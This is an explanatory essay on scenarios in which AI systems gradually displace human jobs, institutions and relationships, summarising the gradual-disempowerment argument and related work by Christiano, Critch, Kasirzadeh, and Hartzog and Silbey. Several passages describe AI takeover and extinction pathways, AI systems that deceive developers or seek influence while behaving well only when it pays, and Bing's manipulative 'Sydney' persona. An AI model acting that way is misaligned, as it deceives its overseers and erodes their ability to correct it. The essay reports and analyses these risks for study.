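# Scenarios in Which Artificial Agents Displace Human Institutions and Relationships

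## What the scenarios claim

Several researchers have described futures in which AI systems take over the roles that people now fill for one another, including paid jobs and public offices as well as the roles of teacher, friend, partner and parent. By the end, human institutions and relationships have disappeared or survive in name only. People adopt the systems one at a time because each works well or costs less. The outcome doesn't require anyone to plan it or any AI system to rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to one version of the idea, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step.

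A hypothetical town of ten thousand people, some decades from now, has a school where AI tutors teach and two adults keep order. At the clinic, a nurse draws blood and software makes the diagnoses. In court, the judge signs what the court's software has drafted. Most residents say they have close friends, and most of those friends are chatbots. Exam results are up, the clinic has no waiting list, and hardly anyone complains of loneliness. The scenario raises the question of what, if anything, the town has lost.

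Residents of a town where artificial agents have replaced the teachers might disagree about the change. A woman who trained as a teacher misses the job she never got. Her brother is content with his own life, but when he asked who could change the school's curriculum, nobody on the town council knew. Their aunt thinks you can only be friends with someone you could let down. Her neighbour remembers six-week waits at the old clinic and finds these complaints sentimental. A sceptic today might doubt that such a town will ever exist, because parents would revolt long before the last teacher left.

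### The terms

Whether the town still has a school depends partly on what an institution is. *What Are Institutions?*, by the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2006), defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", which covers language, money, law and table manners. By that definition the town has kept all its institutions, because the rules still hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Social Institutions* gives a definition by the sociologist Jonathan Turner as typical. Turner's definition refers to positions, roles, norms and values that organise "relatively stable patterns of human activity". He presumably did not have machines in mind, but if the human activity goes, it is unclear that an institution in his sense remains. A workable compromise is to define an institution as a lasting set of roles, rules and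 shared expectations, such as marriage, the courts or the university, and then to ask who fills the roles.

Hodgson counts firms and other organisations as institutions too, but it helps here to distinguish them. An organisation is a single body that acts within an institution, as a firm acts within the institution of employment. A firm that replaces its whole staff with software has changed as an organisation, but employment changes only once such replacements have become common.

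An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through tools or messages, with little or no human direction between steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts a system that answers a question and stops with one that picks its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without approval at every stage. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are a consumer example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot is always on, acts without a prompt, browses the web on its own cloud computer and can sign in to the user's accounts with permission. The user still confirms every payment. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that how much freedom a system has is a separate question from how reliably it uses that freedom.

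Displacement happens when an AI system takes over a person's role. It can be partial. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants can disempower people, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams' work reflects different values from work people would do alone, but outcompetes it because it is more efficient, important work could drift away from human values even while it is still credited to people.

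An institution is hollowed out when it keeps its name and forms but people no longer do the work or make the decisions it exists for. Kulveit and colleagues describe a hollowed-out democracy in which elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

An AI companion is any chatbot or robot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker intended. The definition has to be based on use because people form attachments to general-purpose models as well as to romantic chatbots, as Kulveit and colleagues observe. AI use is a substitute for human contact if more of it means less human contact, and a complement if human contact stays the same or increases. Someone who rehearses an awkward phone call with a chatbot and then makes the call is using the chatbot as a complement.

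Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, state or culture produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas act mostly out of self-interest, yet a customer in a rich country can count on getting a cup. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that present societies are just or satisfy everybody. Societal alignment differs from the alignment of a single AI system with its developer or user. Every system in the imagined town could follow its instructions exactly while the town as a whole changed in ways that no resident had chosen.

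### Two hard cases

Suppose a married couple live together and are fond of each other, but confide only in chatbots. Those chatbots are AI companions, even if they are ordinary office assistants. They have displaced someone only if the couple used to confide in a person. That person may have been a sister or an old friend rather than the spouse, in which case the marriage is much as it was and any damage is to that other relationship. If they had nobody to confide in before, the chatbots displaced no one.

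Whether the chatbots are substitutes for the couple's contact or complements to it depends on how one measures contact. The couple may spend as much time together as before, or more if each comes to dinner in a better mood, but they may now tell each other almost nothing. A survey that measured only time together would miss that change.

Whether the marriage is hollow depends on what marriage is for, since this couple still raises children and pools income well but has little intimacy left. Asking the couple does not quite settle the question. Both may like things as they are, which counts as alignment on the plain definition. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and ten years with a tireless listener could easily change what a person wants from a husband.

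In the court scenario, a judge signs rulings that an AI system drafted. The system need not be an artificial agent, since it can sit idle until somebody sends it a file and stop when the draft is done. A fairly simple tool can therefore take over people's work in an institution, even though the judge keeps her office. Miller (2011), in *Notes to Social Institutions*, points out that someone can perform a function without the official status for it, as when a person with surgical skill but no accreditation performs surgery. The court is the reverse case, because the judge holds the status while the AI system performs the function.

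Long before AI, judges signed many drafts written by law clerks, and few people say this left the courts with only nominal authority. A judge's authority depends on being able to refuse a draft, and on sometimes doing so. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. In Hodgson's account, an institution's powers persist while nobody is using them (the British monarchy does not end when the royal family is asleep), but they may lapse if people exercise them too rarely.

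A judge who rejects one in twenty AI-drafted rulings and writes her own instead presides over a court that uses AI. If she has rejected none in five years, has ninety files a day and employs nobody who could write a ruling from scratch, her power to refuse is mostly formal. The rejection rate alone cannot show whether the drafts are excellent or she has stopped checking them. Finding out would require slipping some bad drafts into her files.

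### What goes, and how it ends

The scenarios differ in what AI systems take over and in how people fare afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The table's entries for paid work, relationships and civic institutions follow their account. The entries for local community are an extrapolation, because they organise the paper around the economy, culture and the state.

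| What AI systems take over | People prosper at the margin | People depend on systems they cannot steer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Labour's share of income falls towards zero; people live on capital, redistribution or a basic income | Markets move too fast for people to take part; AI uses outbid them for land and energy |
| Family and friendship | AI companions serve as partners, advisers and therapists, and human culture thrives in a niche | AI systems can reliably override people's judgement, and people become passive consumers |
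| Local community | Software runs the school and clinic; neighbours meet when they feel like it | Nobody in the town can change or repair the services it lives on |
| Civic institutions | Elections continue and public services improve, but AI systems carry out much of the law | People cannot understand the rules they live under without AI help, and the state treats them as a risk to manage |

The two conditions in the table can look alike from outside while the systems provide well. The difference appears when something goes wrong and people try to change it. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worse condition to cattle on an industrial farm, whose food and housing come from systems they neither understand nor influence. They classify this as absolute disempowerment, a slightly awkward fit because the cattle are fed.

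In the remaining end state, humans are extinct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches the start of one route to extinction, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they cannot afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible because human life takes up substantial resources that a machine economy could put to other uses.

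Some writers expect a crash, while others expect a slow decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) summarises a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until some event triggers society's irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish collapse, extinction and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. The world economy could be disrupted without destroying civilisation, and civilisation could fall without everyone dying. Permanence also needs its own argument, because losing control of something for thirty years does not prove that people can never regain it.

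### Takeovers and coups

In displacement scenarios, humans lose control gradually. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe concerned a sudden takeover, in which an AI system with its own goals acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving its developers. *Dimensional Characterization* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single agent or defining event. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *Gradual disempowerment* that it could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming.

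Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between the two kinds of risk into probability notation. Let $C$ be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let $E$ be the event that humanity ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c),$$

where $C^c$ means that no such catastrophe occurs. A takeover that devastates the world belongs in the first term. The quiet version of displacement belongs in the second, and anyone who estimates existential risk by listing catastrophes has in effect set that term to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no number for either.

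A seizure of power by a few people also differs because people, such as a general or the board of an AI company, remain in control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the debate has often focused on power concentrating in a small group, but ask readers to consider that much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves. The early stages of the two scenarios may be hard to tell apart. In 80,000 Hours' illustration, the firms and politicians who adopt AI first gain from it. Only later does the share price plummet when a board overrules its AI, or an official find that he does not understand a system well enough to change it. An observer in the early years would see a few people becoming more powerful and could reasonably conclude that nothing else was happening.

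### How many people use AI now

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and more than 100 million people were paying for it, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mediasat. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google claims a billion users for its Gemini app and Meta claims over a billion for Meta AI, but these are monthly counts, which TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. All of these figures measure reach and don't distinguish someone who wants a recipe from someone who has stopped calling her friends.

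### Four views of the prospect

Kulveit and colleagues regard displacement as a danger because people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and perhaps also their lives. Others would call even the comfortable version a loss because they think a friendship or a court consists of people dealing with people, which no service can replace, however good. Those who welcome displacement say it would free people from drudgery and six-week waits, and 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. Jedlička finds the forecasts exaggerated because they show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly anyone resisting.

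## The argument that institutions drift once they stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that displacement is dangerous because it removes people's influence over economies, cultures and states. They think these systems serve people now mainly because they cannot run without them. An employer needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a custom dies out if nobody keeps it up. People therefore have some influence over the systems they live in, even if they never vote or complain. If AI systems can supply the same labour and thought, people lose that influence, and nothing guarantees that they will gain another kind.

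Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025. That July they published an eleven-page version in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, which in turn shape everyone's future. At present these systems broadly produce what people want, but they don't do so automatically.
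2. Two things keep them roughly in line. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
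5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. They may become unable even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe.

The argument assumes that AI systems will become competitive with people in almost every role. It does not assume a sudden leap in capability.

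The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exert explicit control when they act to change something, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a shop. They have implicit control when a system has to accommodate them because it needs them. In the imagined town with the AI tutors, parents could always vote out the council that ran the school. They also had some protection because the old teachers lived in the town, had children in the classrooms and would have ignored a really stupid instruction. After the tutors arrive, the parents still have their vote but lose this informal check, which nobody had designed as a safeguard.

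Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Every government in history, including the worst, has needed people to collect taxes and guard prisons. This dependence did not prevent slavery or genocide, so it was never good protection. But a regime that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse, because it had nobody else to rely on.

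The two kinds of control are also connected. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money to withhold, and a strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. People who are no longer needed may keep all their formal rights but achieve less by using them.

### The economy

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. (The first figure measures income and the second measures spending, so they overlap and should not be added.) The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people.

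The customer in the coffee example depends on this circle because she has money to spend mainly from being paid to do something useful. If AI systems do the useful work instead, money by default no longer goes mainly to workers. The café then has less reason to open, even if its owners have nothing against her.

Institutions still needed people after earlier machines arrived because each machine automated a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complicated work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI could take over that decision too, and then whatever work people might have moved into next.

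They illustrate the path with a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is roughly right, a decade of rising wages would be only weak evidence against the argument.

Several pressures push firms along this path:

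- Firms that insist on close human oversight make slower decisions than rivals that do not, and may end up unable to compete.
- An expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.
- Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and employers of AI systems face few equivalents.
- People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. A student who sees AI tutors coming doesn't train as a teacher, and the resulting shortage of teachers becomes a reason to buy more tutors.

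Explicit control weakens at the same time. Some people now refuse to work for industries they consider harmful, which makes it harder for those industries to hire. Competent AI workers would solve this hiring problem.

In the relative version of disempowerment, people stay comfortable and GDP grows quickly. But eventually almost all economic activity might go into running AI systems, including vast computing facilities whose calculations no human understands or has any use for. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to its own purposes.

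People who live on their shares may not stay comfortable for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

People could fall into absolute disempowerment even if AI systems never outbid them for land and energy, because companies might stop making what people need once human customers became a small part of the market. The effects could be uneven. Cheap thinking would make products that consist mostly of thinking, such as entertainment, cheap too, so a person could have an endless supply of films made especially for her but be unable to pay her heating bill.

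### Culture

In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the theory of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed. On this view, ideas, practices, beliefs and values are variants that compete somewhat as genes do. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others, rather like parasites, spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion.

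Until now, both sorts have needed human hosts. A community whose customs badly damaged it tended to lose out to its neighbours, and its customs usually disappeared with it. A creed that forbade its followers to grow food might win converts for a while, but it could not outlast their supplies. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become, though many cruel practices survived because they brought their communities some compensating advantage.

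AI systems can write, translate, recommend and pass on ideas without any human believing them. A creed against farming could then keep spreading after its followers had starved. In less extreme cases, cultural variants would begin to succeed because AI systems process and transmit them easily, regardless of their effect on people. Natural selection does not aim at animals' welfare, but it gave them pain that keeps them from injury and pleasure in eating, because healthy animals reproduce. Culture has likewise served human welfare partly because it depended on live and reasonably healthy humans, and this indirect benefit disappears if culture no longer depends on them.

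Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts and articles went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small. People also did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming, though the personality persisted partly through machines.

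Speed would be a separate danger even if AI systems promoted only what people enjoy. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI systems could generate and test new variants of these far faster, so people would meet the next harmful one before they had learned to recognise the last.

People can come to rely on AI systems for relationships and care without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues write that the average person "regrettably lacks easy access to limitless affection, patience, and understanding" from other people. AI systems can supply all of these, and can provide mentoring, therapy and teaching to far more people than human professionals could. Someone with no one to talk to at two in the morning may well prefer a mediocre listener to none, so people will adopt these systems before they are as good as a human friend or therapist.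 Once much of social life runs through AI systems, people who don't use them begin to miss out, and some parts of culture might become inaccessible without one, much as courts are hard to use without a lawyer.

The abstract of the January paper describes systems that align with human "interests", while the abstract of *Position* uses the word "preferences". Preferences could conflict seriously with interests if AI companions shape what people prefer, as they might for the couple who confide only in chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues respond in the longer paper that one can still examine how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare, whatever those people have come to want.

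Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and in some respects these cultures are livelier than ever, yet they remain marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might become marginal in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues say this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct a culture that was going wrong. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, and networks of AI systems recruit them into ideological battles they can barely follow.

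### The state

Governments have often extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues take this point from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. It implies that citizens' rights depend partly on their usefulness to the state, and Kulveit and colleagues consider three ways in which citizens are useful.

The most basic reason governments need people is tax. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If most revenue comes from the profits of AI systems, that reason weakens, as Kulveit and colleagues think it already has in rentier states.

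States also need people to fight and to keep order. A government cannot treat its soldiers or their families too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire. Automated forces would remove both checks, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop a protest before anyone gathered. Revolution, the last resort of people with no other influence, would become much harder.

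Officials now interpret the law with some discretion and common sense. AI systems could draft, interpret and apply it more consistently, but with less discretion and perhaps in terms that citizens could not understand without help.

Governments have good reasons to automate anyway. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economic planning may fall behind rivals that don't. AI administrators work at night and cost less over time. They also don't take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. Those advantages are hard to separate from the danger, because administrators that always obey will also carry out orders that a human official might rightly refuse.

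As a state comes to need its people less, their complaints carry less weight because the government can manage without their cooperation, and officials would lose little by withdrawing an inconvenient civil liberty. The state might still look like a success, with less crime and little petty corruption, even though its citizens have undergone relative disempowerment. Their disempowerment becomes absolute when the state acts mainly to preserve itself and its procedures exclude human judgement as a source of error or a security risk.

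### Why the systems would not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues think the natural response to their argument is that voters can demand regulation if the economy drifts, and that newspapers and public opinion can push back if the government does. They give three reasons for doubting that this would work.

Economies, states and cultures influence one another through channels that can work for or against human values. Money can pay for a campaign against child labour or one against cigarette regulation. For decades the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. So if companies that employ hardly any people come to hold most of the wealth, they could use the same channels that are supposed to restrain them to influence parliaments and the press.

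Fixing a problem in one part of society can also shift the burden to another. Suppose a government taxes the AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a comfortable income. The economy then serves people again, in the sense that nobody goes hungry. But the government no longer relies on citizens for its revenue, and they now rely on it for their income, so economic leverage has shifted from citizens to the state. The arrangement depends on the state continuing to support people it doesn't need, at a time when it faces its own pressures to drift.

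Other fixes also create new risks. A government might regulate manipulative AI-made culture to protect its citizens, but this would give officials great power over what people read and believe, and make it harder for voters to judge those officials. Giving voters more direct power over the state would guard against that, but it would also leave the state more exposed to whatever the culture had already led voters to want.

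Finally, firms, ministries and lonely people are all adopting AI systems because the systems help them, so no part of society can be relied on to stay out of the process and rescue the rest. Some of those who benefit will also campaign for wider use. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation, and that some people in romantic relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma around such relationships.

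The more value a rule limiting AI sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may end up being those whose populations have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They think people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They also think the loss of influence could be permanent, because people would need influence to win it back.

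### Earlier versions of the argument

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the economic part of this argument in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, then the workers with robots, then the chief executive with better software, and each step raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so the economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody.

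Alexander also described how an economic loop might close without people. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. He thought such a loop would form only by accident, since companies come into existence to meet human demand, directly or through other companies. But he allowed that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the layer below it wants, the mine could end up doing something no customer would have asked for.

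Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. Kulveit and colleagues assume less than he did. They argue that people can lose their influence well before the economy becomes a closed loop, because they no longer earn most of the money.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how an economy full of capable AI systems might go wrong even while its results look good. He argues that machine learning greatly increases people's power to achieve goals they can quickly measure, but helps much less with goals they can't. For example, you can try to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing a thousand messages and keeping whichever works, but trial and error won't help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can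 quickly measure whether he decided well.

Society therefore gets more of what it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors who try to improve the world with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have succeeded. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but in time the system becomes too complicated for them to repair by reasoning about it. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, particularly as they really will be getting richer for some of that time. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". His argument supplies much of the reasoning behind Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI systems will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively.

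The other half of Christiano's essay describes a different danger, that training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well as long as doing so brought them more influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might then fail together, and people could be unable to recover. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require such systems, but it does not rule them out.

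In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why he thought people could not simply reverse course later. He imagined humanity delegating its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from trying. Counting the AI systems loosely as "people", he said that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

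Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued that fixing any one company or system may not help. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms find it quickest to deal with one another, and soon they can mine, build and trade without outside help. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that the companies have done harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not preserving what humans need to live, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies go on to use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

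Critch then varies the details of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. Each version ends the same way. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep going and she catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

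In the production web, competition keeps the process going when one participant drops out, as the shared plan does for the friends. If one company declines to automate, another takes its customers. Critch concludes that making each AI system safe is worthwhile but probably not enough, and that somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure. His essay gives no probability for this process. By 2024 he had put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction at 50 per cent, a figure that Kulveit and colleagues quote. The estimate is his own judgement rather than the output of a model.

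Kulveit and colleagues extended these writers' argument about the competitive economy to culture and the state. This matters because most people would count on governments and public opinion to restrain the companies Critch describes.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Kasirzadeh also argues that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly, but by a different mechanism. She contrasts a decisive risk, the sudden takeover, with an accumulative one, the scenario that Jedlička summarises. In the accumulative scenario, damage to society's ability to absorb shocks builds up until society collapses after an event that a healthier one would have survived. She compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

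Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Basic income schemes have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes that would fund them. People can no longer tell real recordings from fabricated ones, and they censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it impossible to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

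Kasirzadeh acknowledges the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without destroying humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that disruption spreads quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since the supply chains recovered.

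Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's paper as related work, and both accounts involve many AI systems and no single culprit. But the two accounts differ on what the dangerous years would look like. In Kasirzadeh's 2040, people know that things are bad because they have lost their jobs and their trust in what they see. In the gentler version of Kulveit and colleagues' future, services keep running and improve. Only her catastrophe needs a trigger. Among the earlier writers, Christiano comes closest to her scenario in the half of his essay about sudden failure, where a shock brings down many automated systems at once.

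The difference affects what governments should watch for. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. These bodies could catch cyberattacks, market failures and abuses of surveillance. But they might find little to report in a prosperous country where every system worked as intended and the government had stopped needing its citizens.

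## The argument that institutions and relationships consist of people dealing with people

Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country which no longer needs its citizens will stop serving them. Suppose this never happens in the imagined town. The AI tutors teach well for two hundred years, the court's software is fair, and the council changes the curriculum whenever parents ask. Kulveit and colleagues would have little left to worry about, but the aunt who thinks you can only be friends with someone you could let down would still object. She thinks a friendship consists of two people dealing with each other, so in her view the town has fewer friendships than its residents report, however well the chatbots behave.

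Sociologists, lawyers and moral philosophers have argued for versions of her view, and some extend it to courts, universities and newspapers.

### Participation as a means and as part of the thing itself

Parents who sit on a school board mostly do so to make the school better, and many would gladly stop if the school would run just as well without them. A marathon, by contrast, consists of running the distance, so a runner who takes a taxi to the finish line gets there sooner but hasn't run a marathon.

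One can separate the two cases by imagining a replacement that always works perfectly, then asking whether anything is missing. When pipes replace water carriers, only the carriers' wages are lost. When software replaces a person making an apology, the apology itself is missing. Suppose a woman treasures her brother's letter of apology, then learns that his software sends such letters whenever it detects a quarrel, and that he doesn't know it wrote to her. Even if the wording is perfect, her brother hasn't apologised. Many roles have both kinds of value. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, whatever its source, and may also want somebody in the room when she hears it.

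Someone who values human judges as a means would accept software given good evidence that it stayed fair and open to correction, but someone who thinks judging is something people do for one another would refuse it whatever the evidence. The second position is hard to refute but easy to dismiss as wordplay. If a friend is by definition a person, then a chatbot isn't a friend, but a contented user can call it something else. To show that the user has lost something, a defender of this position has to explain why having a person there was valuable, and in several of the best explanations the person is valuable as a means.

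### Hartzog and Silbey on civic institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They posted the article in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, and readers have downloaded it more than 35,000 times from SSRN, a repository for research papers. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Hartzog as explaining that they had planned a more cheerful article, a sequel to a short paper on the upside of deepfakes. That paper had treated the new technology as an opportunity to repair institutions that were already weak.

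According to Hartzog and Silbey, an institution such as medicine consists of shared norms and values, and a hospital that acts on them does more than produce healthy patients. Junior doctors learn there by watching senior ones and being told what they did wrong, and somebody has to answer for a failed operation. In a draft that predates the June revision, Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution gets its legitimacy from such dealings between people and cannot simply impose it from above. These dealings also let people change an organisation's purpose. After the polio vaccine succeeded, for example, the American charity March of Dimes turned from polio to birth defects and premature birth.

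Hartzog and Silbey argue that the "affordances" of AI systems work against all of this. An affordance is a property of an object that invites a particular use, as a coffee mug invites lifting. AI systems invite people to hand over tasks, and Hartzog and Silbey expect this to cause several kinds of damage.

Expertise erodes because staff hand AI systems the work they would have learned from. This leaves the institution worse off whether the systems are right or wrong. If they are right, employees lose their skills and stop passing their knowledge on to their successors. If they are wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistakes.

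When software makes decisions, people lose the stages at which they used to stop and argue. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient learns only that she owes more, so neither she nor the staff can question the rule. Software also will not defy an order. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. They argue that an AI system cannot show moral courage because it has nothing to lose.

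People also become isolated. Someone who spends her days with agreeable software gets less practice working with difficult colleagues, and cooperation depends on people being able to put up with one another.

Hartzog and Silbey apply this to four areas:

- In law, they imagine a citizen who receives a bill for $100,000 in back taxes from a system whose reasoning the government itself cannot explain.
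- In universities, they fear that students will skip the effort by which they learn, and that researchers will drift towards questions that software can quantify.
- In the press, cheap machine-made text buries reporting, because refuting a falsehood takes far more work than producing one. Readers used to flattering chatbots may also lose patience with journalists who tell them unwelcome things.
- In civic life, they draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*. Putnam argues that communities run on favours that people do without expecting anything specific back, trusting that somebody will help them later. A chatbot cannot take part in that exchange, and an AI agent that does the shopping removes the conversation with the grocer.

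Much of their evidence concerns AI systems that work badly. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves, in which 42 per cent of people who received it from co-workers came to see the sender as less trustworthy. They also cite reports that an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration invented studies. These are good reasons to distrust present tools, but a perfect replacement would not produce workslop or invent studies. The claims that AI systems can only look backwards and rarely produce original ideas are also about capability, and will probably be the first to become outdated. Marcus hoped that they would add the word "Generative" to the title, since their critique applies to current approaches and not to every conceivable AI. Objections that a better design would meet treat the people in an institution as a means to its results.

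Petrov's courage was also a means of preventing nuclear war. A more reliable warning system would have made it unnecessary, and the people in the target cities would presumably have been satisfied with one. A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology is more relevant to the argument, because half the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Students could feel this way even if the software were excellent, but the survey did not measure whether they lost anything as a result.

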